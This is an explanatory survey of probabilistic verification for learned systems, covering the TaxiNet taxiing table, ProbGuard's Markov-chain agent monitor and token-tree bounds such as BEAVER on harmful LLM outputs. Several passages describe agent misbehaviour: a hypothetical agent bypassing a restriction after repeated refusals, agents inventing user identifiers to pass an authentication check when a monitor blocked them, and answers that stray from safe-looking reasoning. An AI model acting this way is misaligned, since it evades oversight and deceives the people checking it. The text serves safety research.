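Supermartingale certificates and exact Markov chains both need a description of how the system behaves. Nobody can write one down for the images a camera will record at an airport, or for the steps a language model will take to cook dinner. A checker can still observe such a system, estimate its transition probabilities and analyse the estimated model. The result is only as reliable as the estimates and the choice of states.

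### Replacing a camera with a table

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading angle and distance from the centre line. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated how likely a taxiing aircraft is to stray more than 8 metres from the centre line, which takes it off the taxiway, or to turn by more than 35 degrees. The answer depends on the images the camera produces as well as on the network's weights, so they replaced the camera and the network with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true position.

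To fill in the table, they divided distances into five ranges and headings into three, ran 11,108 labelled images through the network and counted its answers. These are the counts for the heading:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing the first row by its total of 7,035 gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. The network therefore mistakes a straight heading for a left one in 30% of images. A similar table covers the distance. The size of the tables depends only on the number of ranges, so a larger network would not make the check harder.

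### Two misreadings in a row

The model checker PRISM combines the tables with the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion. In this model, an aircraft that turns right from the centre line ends up right of the line and pointing right. If it turns right again, it exceeds 35 degrees. For short runs, one can calculate the risk by hand from the published code.

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. The controller turns right if the network places the aircraft on the line but pointing left, or left of the line and not pointing right. The network places it on the line with probability 0.842 and left of the line with probability 0.010, so

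P(first right turn) = 0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) ≈ 0.266

The aircraft now points right, and the last row of the table applies. The network reads this heading as left with probability 211/1,972 = 0.107 and as straight with probability 0.377. From this position, it places the aircraft on the line with probability 0.339 and left of it with probability 0.001. This gives

P(second right turn) = 0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) ≈ 0.037

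The product is about 0.0098. Two left turns add almost nothing, because the network never mistook left for right in the 2,101 images of left headings. The same method gives the other risks:

| Event | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Turns too far within two moves | 0.98% | 0.43% |
| Turns too far within three moves | 1.7% | 0.76% |
| Leaves the taxiway within three moves | 0.91% | 0.40% |

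The guard rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues used decision trees on 5,554 separate images to find patterns in the activity of the network's later layers, and built the guard from these patterns. One pattern occurred in 755 of the images, and the network's estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees on all of them. In the main data set, the guard rejected 18% of the images, and heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for the rest. This modest improvement cut the risks by more than half because an accident takes several mistakes in a row.

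The system takes another picture after each rejection and aborts after ten rejections in a row. If each picture fails independently with probability 0.179, it aborts about once in 30 million attempts. In fog, however, the next picture will probably fail too.

The risk calculation has the same weakness. It treats the two misreadings of the heading as independent, which gives a probability of 0.304 × 0.107 ≈ 0.033 that both occur. If the same shadow caused both errors, that probability could be as high as 0.107. One could add the lighting to the state, but this would require a separate table for each kind of lighting.

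### From uncertain entries to an uncertain risk

The entries in the table are estimates. The entry 0.107 comes from 211 misreadings in 1,972 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.094 to 0.121. Replacing 0.107 with the lower or upper end of this interval changes the two-move risk from 0.98% to 0.86% or 1.1%, respectively.

The other entries are uncertain too, and their errors can add up. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the program FACT to account for the uncertainty in every entry. It expresses the risk as a formula in the unknown probabilities, computes intervals that hold for all the probabilities at once, and finds the lowest and highest risk within those intervals. The range between the two was narrower with the guard than without it.

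This analysis takes far longer than the basic one. PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds for a run of about 30 steps, while FACT could not get beyond three moves within two hours. To reach three moves, Păsăreanu and colleagues had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data. But a misreading with a probability of about 0.14% could still fail to appear in 2,101 images. Including such errors made very little difference in a shorter run, but they could matter more over longer ones.

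A companion paper, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), removes the error probabilities from the safety argument. It starts from the controller and the motion model and computes which sequences of estimates are certain to keep the aircraft safe. A monitor then compares the network's outputs with these sequences. The guarantee holds in any weather, provided the controller and motion models are correct. The error probabilities are used only to predict how often the monitor would have to intervene.

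### Turning an agent's log into a Markov chain

An agent based on a language model usually has no separate controller or motion model, so the whole chain has to be estimated from logs. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates such a chain before deployment and uses it to predict violations during a run.

One of their examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Its state records only whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. These three yes-or-no values give at most eight states, and fewer after removing impossible combinations. The abstraction discards everything else, including the agent's instructions and reasoning.

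The next step is to count the transitions in the logs. In the example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and 31 times the stove was on at the next step, so the estimated probability is 31/184, or 16.85%. Some transitions may be possible but absent from the logs. ProbGuard therefore adds one imaginary observation for every transition that the rules of the domain allow:

estimated probability = (times observed + 1) / (all departures from the state + number of allowed successors)

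With 184 departures and three allowed successors, a transition that never occurred gets a probability of 1/187, or about 0.5%.

During a run, the monitor looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state. If that probability is below a threshold, the monitor can halt the agent or add a warning to its prompt. For example, if the threshold is 0.9 and the predicted probability is 0.86, the monitor could add a warning that names the safety rule, the current state and the risky transition. The agent might then turn off the stove before leaving. Because ProbGuard can calculate the probabilities in advance, each lookup takes less than 50 milliseconds for models with up to 32 states.

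Wang and Wei also applied the method to Apollo, driving software that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. Some traffic rules, such as stopping within ten seconds at a yellow light, have a deadline. For these, they add a countdown to the state and count a violation if it runs out.

### How many runs the estimate needs

ProbGuard's guarantee adapts a theorem by Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020). Let S be the number of states, ε the permitted error and 1 − δ the confidence. In a slightly simplified form, it is enough to observe every state at least

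n = (1.1 × B)² × ln(2S/δ) / (2ε²)

times. The predicted probability of staying safe then differs from the true one by at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. Apart from the first factor, this is Hoeffding's formula with the permitted error probability divided among the states. The number B measures how much small errors in the transitions can grow in the final answer. For eight states, an error of 0.1, a confidence of 95% and B = 1, each state needs about 350 observations. If B is 10, it needs 35,000.

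B is large for systems that rarely change state. Suppose a car crashes at each step with probability 0.00001, arrives with probability 0.00001, and otherwise keeps driving. It eventually crashes with probability 1/2. If the crash probability per step were 0.00002, this probability would be 2/3, so an error of 0.00001 changes the result by about 17 percentage points.

In the driving experiments, B was between 10 million and 100 million, which made the guarantee impractical. Wang and Wei instead used the raw frequencies, without imaginary observations. The resulting guarantee is weaker, covering only the property being monitored, and requires 185 to 1,016 runs. Hoeffding's inequality also gives 185 runs for estimating one probability to within 0.1 by counting. For the household agent, B was between 1 and 481, and the stronger guarantee required between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

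The experiments used 30 runs for each driving scenario or household task. Simply counting violations in 30 runs would give a 95% error margin of 25 percentage points. Wang and Wei acknowledge that 30 runs are too few for either guarantee, so the monitor's predictions in these tests are uncertified estimates. They say they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with realistic amounts of data.

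### Early warnings and false alarms

The driving tests measured how many seconds before a violation the monitor issued its first warning. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor warns when the predicted chance of staying safe is below 30%, so higher thresholds are stricter.

| Violation | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Red light, first scenario | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
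| Red light, second scenario | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| Red light, third scenario | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| Collision, first scenario | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| Collision, second scenario | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| False alarms in safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, is of little use because at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run. At a threshold of 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. At its lowest setting, REDriver, an earlier monitor, gave no advance warning in three of the scenarios and at most about four seconds in the others.

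The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. These are its results with and without the monitor:

| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

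Per 100 tasks, halting the agent at 0.9 prevented 38 unsafe outcomes but led to 49 fewer completed tasks. Warning the agent prevented 27 unsafe outcomes and led to 12 fewer completed tasks. Halting may still be the better choice for an agent that can do irreversible damage, because one task in seven remained unsafe with warnings.

AgentGuard (Koohestani, 2025) estimates its model during operation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it learns an MDP of the agent's behaviour and repeatedly applies probabilistic model checking to it. Such a model can follow changes in the agent's behaviour, but it is based on little data when a new behaviour first appears. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) counts AgentGuard among the local safeguards for a single agent's run and notes that most work on monitoring does not connect such safeguards to requirements, simulations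 and audits.

### Adding up risks without assuming independence

A monitor may be uncertain about what an agent has already done. For example, it may have to decide whether the agent can send an email when the agent may have read confidential files. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that such an action breaks a security policy.

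In their main example, an agent wants to send text based on two messages to an outside service. The policy forbids this if either message refers to a certain company's confidential business. A classifier gives the first message a probability of 0.45 and the second 0.25. A monitor that blocks only messages with a probability of at least 0.5 allows the action, because each message passes separately. But the probability that at least one of them is confidential may be higher:

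| Relation between the two messages | Probability that at least one is confidential |
|---|---|
| The second is confidential only if the first is | 0.45 |
| Independent | 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59 |
| Never both confidential | 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 |

If nothing is known about how the two are related, the only safe bound is 0.70, so a monitor with an overall limit of 0.5 blocks the action. If they are known to be positively correlated, the bound falls to 0.59.

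The method applies the same reasoning to chains of tool calls. Suppose a file is sensitive with probability 0.9, and a redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The agent redacts this file, merges it with another that is sensitive with probability 0.2, and is about to email the result. If these events are independent, the first file is still sensitive with probability 0.09, and the merged file with probability 0.272. In the worst case, the tool fails only on sensitive files and the other file is sensitive only when the redaction works, so the merged file is sensitive with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Running the tool twice may not help, since it may miss the same name both times.

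Finding the exact worst case means considering every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. Every probability distribution satisfies their constraints, but so do some sets of numbers that no distribution could produce. The maximum they compute can therefore be too high but never too low.

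The tests covered 197 command-line runs and 377 runs with other tools, excluding those with more than 12 facts and rules because the exact answer took too long to compute. The monitor blocked every action whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit, as it must, and at least 98% of the actions it blocked did exceed it. Simulation that assumed independence missed 30% to 40% of the risky command-line actions. The new method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per run on average. The results show that the fast bound is close to the exact one, but they don't show how often agents leak data, because the probabilities in these tests were random numbers.

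Worst-case bounds become less useful as runs get longer. If an agent merges 20 files, each sensitive with probability 0.05, the bound on the probability that the result is sensitive is 1, while the probability would be 0.64 if the files were independent. The method also needs a rule for how each tool passes on sensitive data. Such a rule is easy to write for a command that copies a file, but agents often write their own scripts, which nobody can model in advance.

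### When the future depends on more than the state

The TaxiNet and ProbGuard chains both assume that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. An abstraction can break this assumption even if the full system satisfies it.

Suppose an agent always accepts two refusals of permission and bypasses the restriction after the third. If the abstract state is just "refused", one third of the refusals in the logs lead to a bypass. The estimated chain predicts a bypass with probability 1/3 after every refusal, although the true probability is 0 after the first two and 1 after the third. A monitor that halts the agent only when the predicted risk at the next step exceeds 50% would never halt it. Collecting more logs would not correct the estimate. Adding the number of refusals to the state solves the problem, but whoever defines the state has to know that the number matters.

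Wang and Wei warn that an abstraction may leave out such delayed effects and that their guarantee does not cover the resulting errors. Solko-Breslin and colleagues avoid this problem because they analyse the tool calls that took place instead of predicting the next ones.

### When conditions or opponents change

All these estimates also depend on the system operating under the same conditions in which the data were collected. For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues state that the test images must be independent samples from the distribution that the camera will encounter, and that this distribution must stay fixed. Snow on the taxiway can make every entry in the table wrong, and the confidence intervals do not account for this error.

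A monitor can itself change how an agent behaves. ProbGuard learns from runs without interventions, so its chain no longer describes the agent once a warning has changed the agent's plans. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), which Dantas and colleagues discuss, Sah, Srivastava and colleagues studied agents that handle customer transactions. A monitor blocked up to 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked an action, the agents often tried another way, such as inventing user identifiers to pass an authentication check.

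A hostile user is harder to account for, because the estimated probabilities are averages over the inputs in the logs. If most of the delivery robot's customers choose between careful and fast at random, the estimated risk will be too low for a customer who always chooses fast. Treating the customer's choices as actions and estimating an MDP allows a worst-case calculation, but it requires enough observations of every choice in every state, including choices that ordinary customers never make. An attacker can also use something the abstraction leaves out, such as an oven when the model records only the stove.

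The DeepMind method assumes that an attacker may know the policy and the tools' failure rates but cannot change those rates. In the redaction example, an attacker might disguise confidential data so that the tool always misses it. The failure probability is then 1 instead of 0.1, and the risk is at least 0.9, although the monitor still gives a bound of 0.3. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest using tools only on trusted inputs or making them robust to manipulation, but leave open how to verify that either works.

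### How rare such checks are

Probabilistic checks of language-model agents are still rare. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans, which were found in a May 2026 search. Only one, ProbGuard, used a probabilistic model such as a Markov chain, while 13 relied on temporal logic. A repeat search in September found AgentGuard, which the first had missed.

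The survey rates the evidence for ProbGuard's early warnings "Very Low", its lowest rating, partly because it comes from a single study. The rating means that further studies would probably find substantially different figures. The survey still recommends probabilistic monitoring for high-stakes uses and credits it with formal accuracy bounds, but ProbGuard's 30-run models did not meet those bounds.

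## Bounds on what a language model will answer to one prompt

When a Markov chain is estimated from an agent's logs, both its states and its probabilities can be wrong. Text from a language model requires no such estimate, because the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at each step, and anyone who has the weights can read these probabilities. In principle, one can therefore calculate exactly how likely the model is to give a harmful answer to a particular prompt, though the main obstacle is the number of possible answers.

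### A Markov chain whose states are texts

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that a language model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited context window is equivalent to a finite Markov chain. Each state is a text that fits in the window. Each transition adds a token to the end of the text and, if the window is already full, drops the oldest token. If the vocabulary is 0 and 1 and the window holds three tokens, the chain has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and from 101 it can move only to 010 or 011.

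Chen and colleagues' undecidability results depend on unlimited memory, which a finite chain lacks, so the standard methods can in principle compute the probability of any PCTL property. But a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens give about Tᴷ states. For OpenAI's GPT-3, this is about 10⁹⁶²⁸ states, with 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions by Zekri and colleagues' count, which is more than any model checker can store.

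Questions about outputs of unlimited length would also have useless answers. Every token has a nonzero probability, so a model that never stopped would eventually write every text that fits in its context window, including harmful ones.

Practical methods therefore fix the prompt and limit the length of the answer. The chain then becomes a tree that starts at the prompt and branches at every token. It has no loops, so a single pass from the leaves back to the root gives the exact probability of any reachability property. But with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are still about 10¹⁶⁶ possible answers of 32 tokens.

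### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

Most of these answers are extremely unlikely. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) introduced LLMCHECKER, a tool that shrinks the tree by dropping unlikely tokens. The user chooses a length L, a probability threshold α and a maximum number of tokens k. After each text, the tool keeps the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to at least α or it has kept k of them. It assigns the remaining probability to a terminal state, where generation ends.

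Suppose the next token has probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, and α is 0.8. The tool keeps the first three tokens, whose probabilities sum to 0.85, and sends the remaining 0.15 to the terminal state. It then repeats this for each of the three longer texts until they have L new tokens.

The user also supplies a function that gives each text a whole-number score, such as a sentiment score or a measure of similarity to a copyrighted passage. In one test, the prompt was "The player won because", and the score was positive if the continuation leaned towards male terms and negative if it leaned towards female ones. The model checker Storm then evaluated the formula

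P=? [ F gender > 0 ]

With α = 0.8 and k = 15, the chain for five new tokens from Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had 255,085 states. It took 6.4 hours to build and another 7 hours to check. The probability of a male-leaning text was 0.0365, and a separate check gave 0.0030 for a female-leaning one.

The size of the chain depends heavily on how evenly a model spreads its probability. With the same settings, the chain for Llama-2-7B had 188,108 states. The chain for Gemma-7B had only 94 and took seven seconds to build, but Gemma's continuations were useless for this test.

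### What the discarded probability can hide

These results are exact for the reduced chain. For the language model itself they are only lower bounds, because some of the discarded texts may have the property too. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, point out that the reduced chain keeps at least αᴸ of the total probability, provided that the limit of k tokens never cuts a step short of α. This share shrinks quickly as answers get longer:

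| Share kept at each step | 5 tokens | 32 tokens | 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.0008 | below 10⁻²⁹ |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

In the Mistral test, the chain may have discarded up to 67% of the probability, or more if the limit of 15 tokens took effect. The true probability could then be between 0.04 and 0.71 for a male-leaning text and between 0.003 and 0.68 for a female-leaning one. Since these ranges overlap, the check can't show which kind of text the full model is more likely to write.

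A smaller k can also exclude relevant texts. For Gemma-2B and two new tokens, raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the probability of a male-leaning text from 0.004 to 0.005 and the number of states in the chain from 499 to 9,637.

Kapoor and colleagues adapted the method to harmful requests. They built trees eight tokens deep and used a second language model to judge whether each continuation was harmful. Four open models refused all of 100 harmful requests when they always chose the most likely token. In the trees for the same requests, however, harmful continuations had a probability of 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. The true figures may be higher because the trees kept at most two tokens per step. The judge also assesses only the opening of an answer, since eight tokens are about six words.

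LLMCHECKER's developers have since turned the discarded probability into an explicit part of the result. In Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, the theorem for a property of finished outputs is

found ≤ true probability ≤ found + discarded + cut off

Here "found" is the total probability of outputs in the tree that have the property, "discarded" is the total probability of branches the tool dropped as too unlikely, and "cut off" is the total probability of outputs that reached the length limit before they ended. The upper bound assumes that every output missing from the tree has the property.

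One test used a small model that plans the steps for manufacturing a part, with a vocabulary of 53 tokens and a length limit of 20. When trained on 15% of the data, the model got every test case right, but the valid plans in the tree had a total probability of only 0.907 on average. The remaining 0.093 went to unlikely alternatives. Checking only the most likely output misses these. With 70% of the data, the average probability of a valid plan was between 0.974 and 1.

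If the property is a violation, a result of zero proves little by itself. With 10% or more of the data, no plan in the trees had its steps in the wrong order. But at 30%, the trees left out an average probability of 0.051, so wrongly ordered plans could still occur with up to that probability on average.

A refinement step reopens the discarded branches that carry the most probability. Five rounds lowered the median discarded probability for the best-trained model from 0.027 to 0.021. Part of the remainder is very hard to recover because it is spread across a great many extremely unlikely outputs.

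### Expanding the likeliest text first

LLMCHECKER applies the same cut at every step, even to a text that the model has only a one-in-a-million chance of writing. Working wherever the most probability is still undecided makes better use of computing time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this, updating a lower and an upper bound as it goes.

BEAVER stores the texts it has explored in a token trie, a tree in which texts with the same beginning share a branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability that the model starts its answer with that text. The leaves of the trie form the frontier, which has three parts:

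- finished answers that pass the safety test
- finished answers that fail it
- unresolved texts, which are unfinished or still untested

The total probabilities of these three parts, S, V and U, always add up to 1, and the chance of a safe answer lies between S and S + U, which equals 1 − V. At each step BEAVER takes the most likely unresolved text. If it is a finished answer, the test determines whether it is safe. If it is unfinished, one forward pass (a single run of the network) gives the probabilities of all its continuations, which become new leaves.

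Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for the door code of an office, which is 4071, and an answer is safe if it does not contain the code. These are the first three forward passes:

| Pass | Text expanded | Continuations, with the probability of the whole text | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | "Sorry" 0.70, "Code" 0.20, "Maybe" 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | "Sorry" | end of answer 0.63, "but" 0.07 | 0.63 | 1 |
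| 3 | "Code" | "4071" 0.16, "unknown" 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

After the second pass, "Sorry" is a finished, safe answer, so the lower bound rises to 0.63. After the third, "Code 4071" contains the code. No later text can remove it, so BEAVER can immediately count the text as a failure and lower the upper bound to 0.84. The unresolved texts are "Maybe", "Sorry but" and "Code unknown", with a total probability of 0.21.

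The chance of a leak is therefore between 0.16 and 0.37. If at least 90% of answers must be safe, the model fails the requirement for this prompt, and further passes cannot change that result.

The bounds are valid after every step, so the user can stop at any time. BEAVER also drops very unlikely tokens to save memory. It includes their probability in the upper bound, as if they all led to safe answers, but not in the lower bound, so the bounds still apply to the full model.

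### Why this order needs the fewest passes

BEAVER stops when every unresolved text has a probability of at most ε, a tolerance that the user chooses. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order reaches this point in fewer forward passes. The proof relies on the fact that adding a token never makes a text more likely:

1. Any method must expand every unfinished text with a probability above ε, because leaving one out would violate the tolerance.
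2. The beginnings of such a text are at least as likely as the text itself, so they are above ε too. A method that always expands the likeliest text therefore reaches all of them without first expanding anything at or below ε.
3. Once it has expanded them all, every remaining unfinished text has a probability of at most ε, and it stops. It has made only the passes that every method has to make.

In the example with ε = 0.08, every method must expand the empty text, "Sorry", "Code" and "Maybe". If no continuation of "Maybe" has a probability above 0.08, these four passes are enough.

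The number of passes BEAVER needs is also limited. The probabilities of different texts of the same length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε texts of that length can each have a probability above ε. With ε = 0.001 and answers of up to 32 tokens, BEAVER therefore needs fewer than 32,000 passes, whatever the size of the network or the vocabulary.

Reaching the tolerance doesn't guarantee useful bounds. If an answer could begin with any of 1,000 equally likely words, a single pass would reduce the probability of every unresolved text to 0.001, but the bounds would still be 0 and 1. The theorem also doesn't show that this order reaches a verdict fastest. Extending a text with probability 0.3 that is about to end may resolve more probability than extending one with probability 0.5 that can continue in thousands of ways.

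### Results for five open models

The experiments tested five open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the privacy task, the model completed an email address, and an answer failed if it contained one of 3,294 addresses from the leaked emails of the energy company Enron. In the code task, the model continued a C or C++ program from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure, and pattern-matching rules classified the continuation as secure or insecure. In the toxicity task, the model continued a provocative sentence, and an automatic classifier rated the result. Answers had at most 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the other two.

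Each task had 300 prompts, which combined such a request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. A prompt counts as risky if the chance of a safe answer is certain to be below 0.9, as safe if it is certain to be at least 0.9, and otherwise as open. These are the numbers of risky, safe and open prompts:

| Model | Privacy | Code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
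| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER settled almost all the privacy prompts, because an email address is short and the model usually has only a few candidates. It left 40% to 54% of the code prompts unsettled. A model's results also varied between tasks. Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts on toxicity, but on code it was close to Gemma-3-12B.

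Checks took about two minutes per prompt for code and toxicity and 3.5 seconds for privacy, with 32 prompts running at once on one or two H100 GPUs. In the toxicity task, the classifier took 73% of the time.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that samples complete answers and sums the exact probabilities of the distinct ones, so repeated samples add nothing to the total. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On code, it certified 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many passes.

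Statistical model checking would be a stronger competitor to BEAVER, because it counts repeated answers and accepts a small risk of error. Gemma-3-12B's answers in the toxicity task were toxic with an average probability of at least 0.68. If five of ten sampled answers are toxic, one can reject with more than 99% confidence the claim that at least 90% of the model's answers are safe. Sampling ten answers takes at most 320 passes, while BEAVER used 595 on average for this model. BEAVER's advantage is that its verdict has no sampling error.

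Small risks are a further problem for BEAVER. For Qwen3-4B on code, a lower tolerance narrowed the bounds only slowly:

| Tolerance ε | Average passes | Average distance between bounds | Open prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 99 |

If this trend continued, reducing the average distance to 0.001 would take more than 10 billion passes per prompt. By contrast, sampling 3,000 answers would take fewer than 100,000 passes and, if none failed, would put the risk below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

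### From one prompt to many

A bound for one prompt is weak evidence about similar prompts. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with near-synonyms in the gender test, male-leaning continuations were much more likely with "athlete" and "champ" than with "contestant" and "jock".

One can instead check a random sample of prompts. For each task, BEAVER randomly sampled 300 prompts from a collection of between 4,096 and 10,000 combinations of requests and manipulative instructions. A Clopper-Pearson interval then uses the number of risky prompts in the sample to bound the fraction that are risky in the whole collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts and at least 27% of the code prompts are risky for each of the five models. For toxicity, the lower bound ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

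These lower limits hold for the true share of risky prompts, because open prompts count as not risky. The upper limits apply only to the share that BEAVER would certify as risky, and the true share may be higher. The figures also describe only one collection of attacks, and an attacker looking for the worst prompt can choose one from outside it.

### Answers that depart from their reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The chain is usually too long for BEAVER, but BEAVER can treat a sampled chain as part of the prompt and bound only the answer that follows. Wadhwa and colleagues used this to find out how often a safe-looking chain leads to a risky answer. They sampled 50 chains per prompt from each of two models, with ten prompts per task. They counted a toxicity chain as safe if it ended in a decision to refuse, and a code chain as safe if its draft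 code passed the test.

| Model | Task | Safe-looking chains | Chains whose answer was certified risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Toxicity | 103 | 6 (6%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Toxicity | 301 | 9 (3%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Code | 164 | 80 (49%) |

In the cases that the researchers inspected, the draft passed the test because it stopped before the insecure line, which then appeared in the answer. The code figures therefore do not necessarily mean that the models planned safe code and then switched to insecure code. Somebody who monitored only the reasoning would still have missed the problem.

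Refusals were hard to certify as safe. Among the chains that ended in a decision to refuse, BEAVER certified the answer as safe in 45 of 103 for the first model and 1 of 301 for the second. A model can phrase a refusal in many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance, so most of the probability remains unresolved. Harmless behaviour with many possible wordings can therefore be harder to certify than a single fixed reply.

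### Longer answers

Length makes this problem worse. Suppose the most likely next token always has a probability of 0.9. The most likely 32-token answer then has a probability of 0.034, and the most likely 66-token answer has a probability below 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would not resolve any safe answer of 66 tokens, so the lower bound would stay at 0. It could still certify a prompt as risky if the harm appeared early, because it can count an answer as a failure before the answer ends.

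A "safe" verdict also covers only the first 32 tokens of an answer, because BEAVER treats an answer that reaches this limit as finished. A model might start with two harmless sentences and continue with something harmful.

For longer answers, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives only a lower bound on the probability of harm. Its method searches for harmful answers of up to 128 tokens and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. To guide the search, it first collects harmful and harmless example answers and takes the difference between the network's average internal activations for the two groups as a direction associated with harm. The search then favours texts that are both likely and close to this direction. A poor direction slows the search, but the bound remains valid because the sum includes only answers that failed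 the test, each with its exact probability.

The experiments used requests for dangerous or criminal information and a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answer within this budget. The new method usually found some, but its lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer ranged from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶. For one request, the lower bound was about one in a million, while sampling gave an upper bound of 10%, so the true probability remained very uncertain.

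A language model gives every text some probability, so a nonzero lower bound is unsurprising. The harmful examples are more useful, because developers can use them in further training. In one experiment, the search found a token that had a low probability but was consistently among the ten most likely, and it led to harmful answers whenever it appeared.

A lower bound on harm can show that a prompt is risky, but not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this method and ran it on 50 prompts per task. It certified 6 to 20 prompts as risky, depending on the model and the task, while BEAVER certified 8 to 47 with roughly the same budget.

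Rare-event estimation can also handle complete answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that importance sampling with 1,000 answers gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples. But this method gives no certified upper bound. The longest answers for which any of these methods has provided both lower and upper bounds are still BEAVER's, at 32 tokens.

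### Sampling settings and access to the probabilities

The main BEAVER results apply to sampling at temperature 1, which uses the network's probabilities unchanged. Sampling divides the network's scores by the temperature before softmax turns them into probabilities, so a lower temperature makes likely tokens even more likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.99 and 0.01.

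This makes the check easier, because fewer texts have a noticeable probability. The results for Qwen3-4B on the 300 code prompts were:

| Sampling | Risky | Safe | Open | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 103 | 53 | 144 | 1,134 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98 | 148 | 54 | 531 |
| Always the likeliest token | 85 | 215 | 0 | 27 |

A company that runs its own model can check it at the temperature setting it uses. A certificate at a low temperature offers little protection for a model with public weights, because anyone can raise the temperature.

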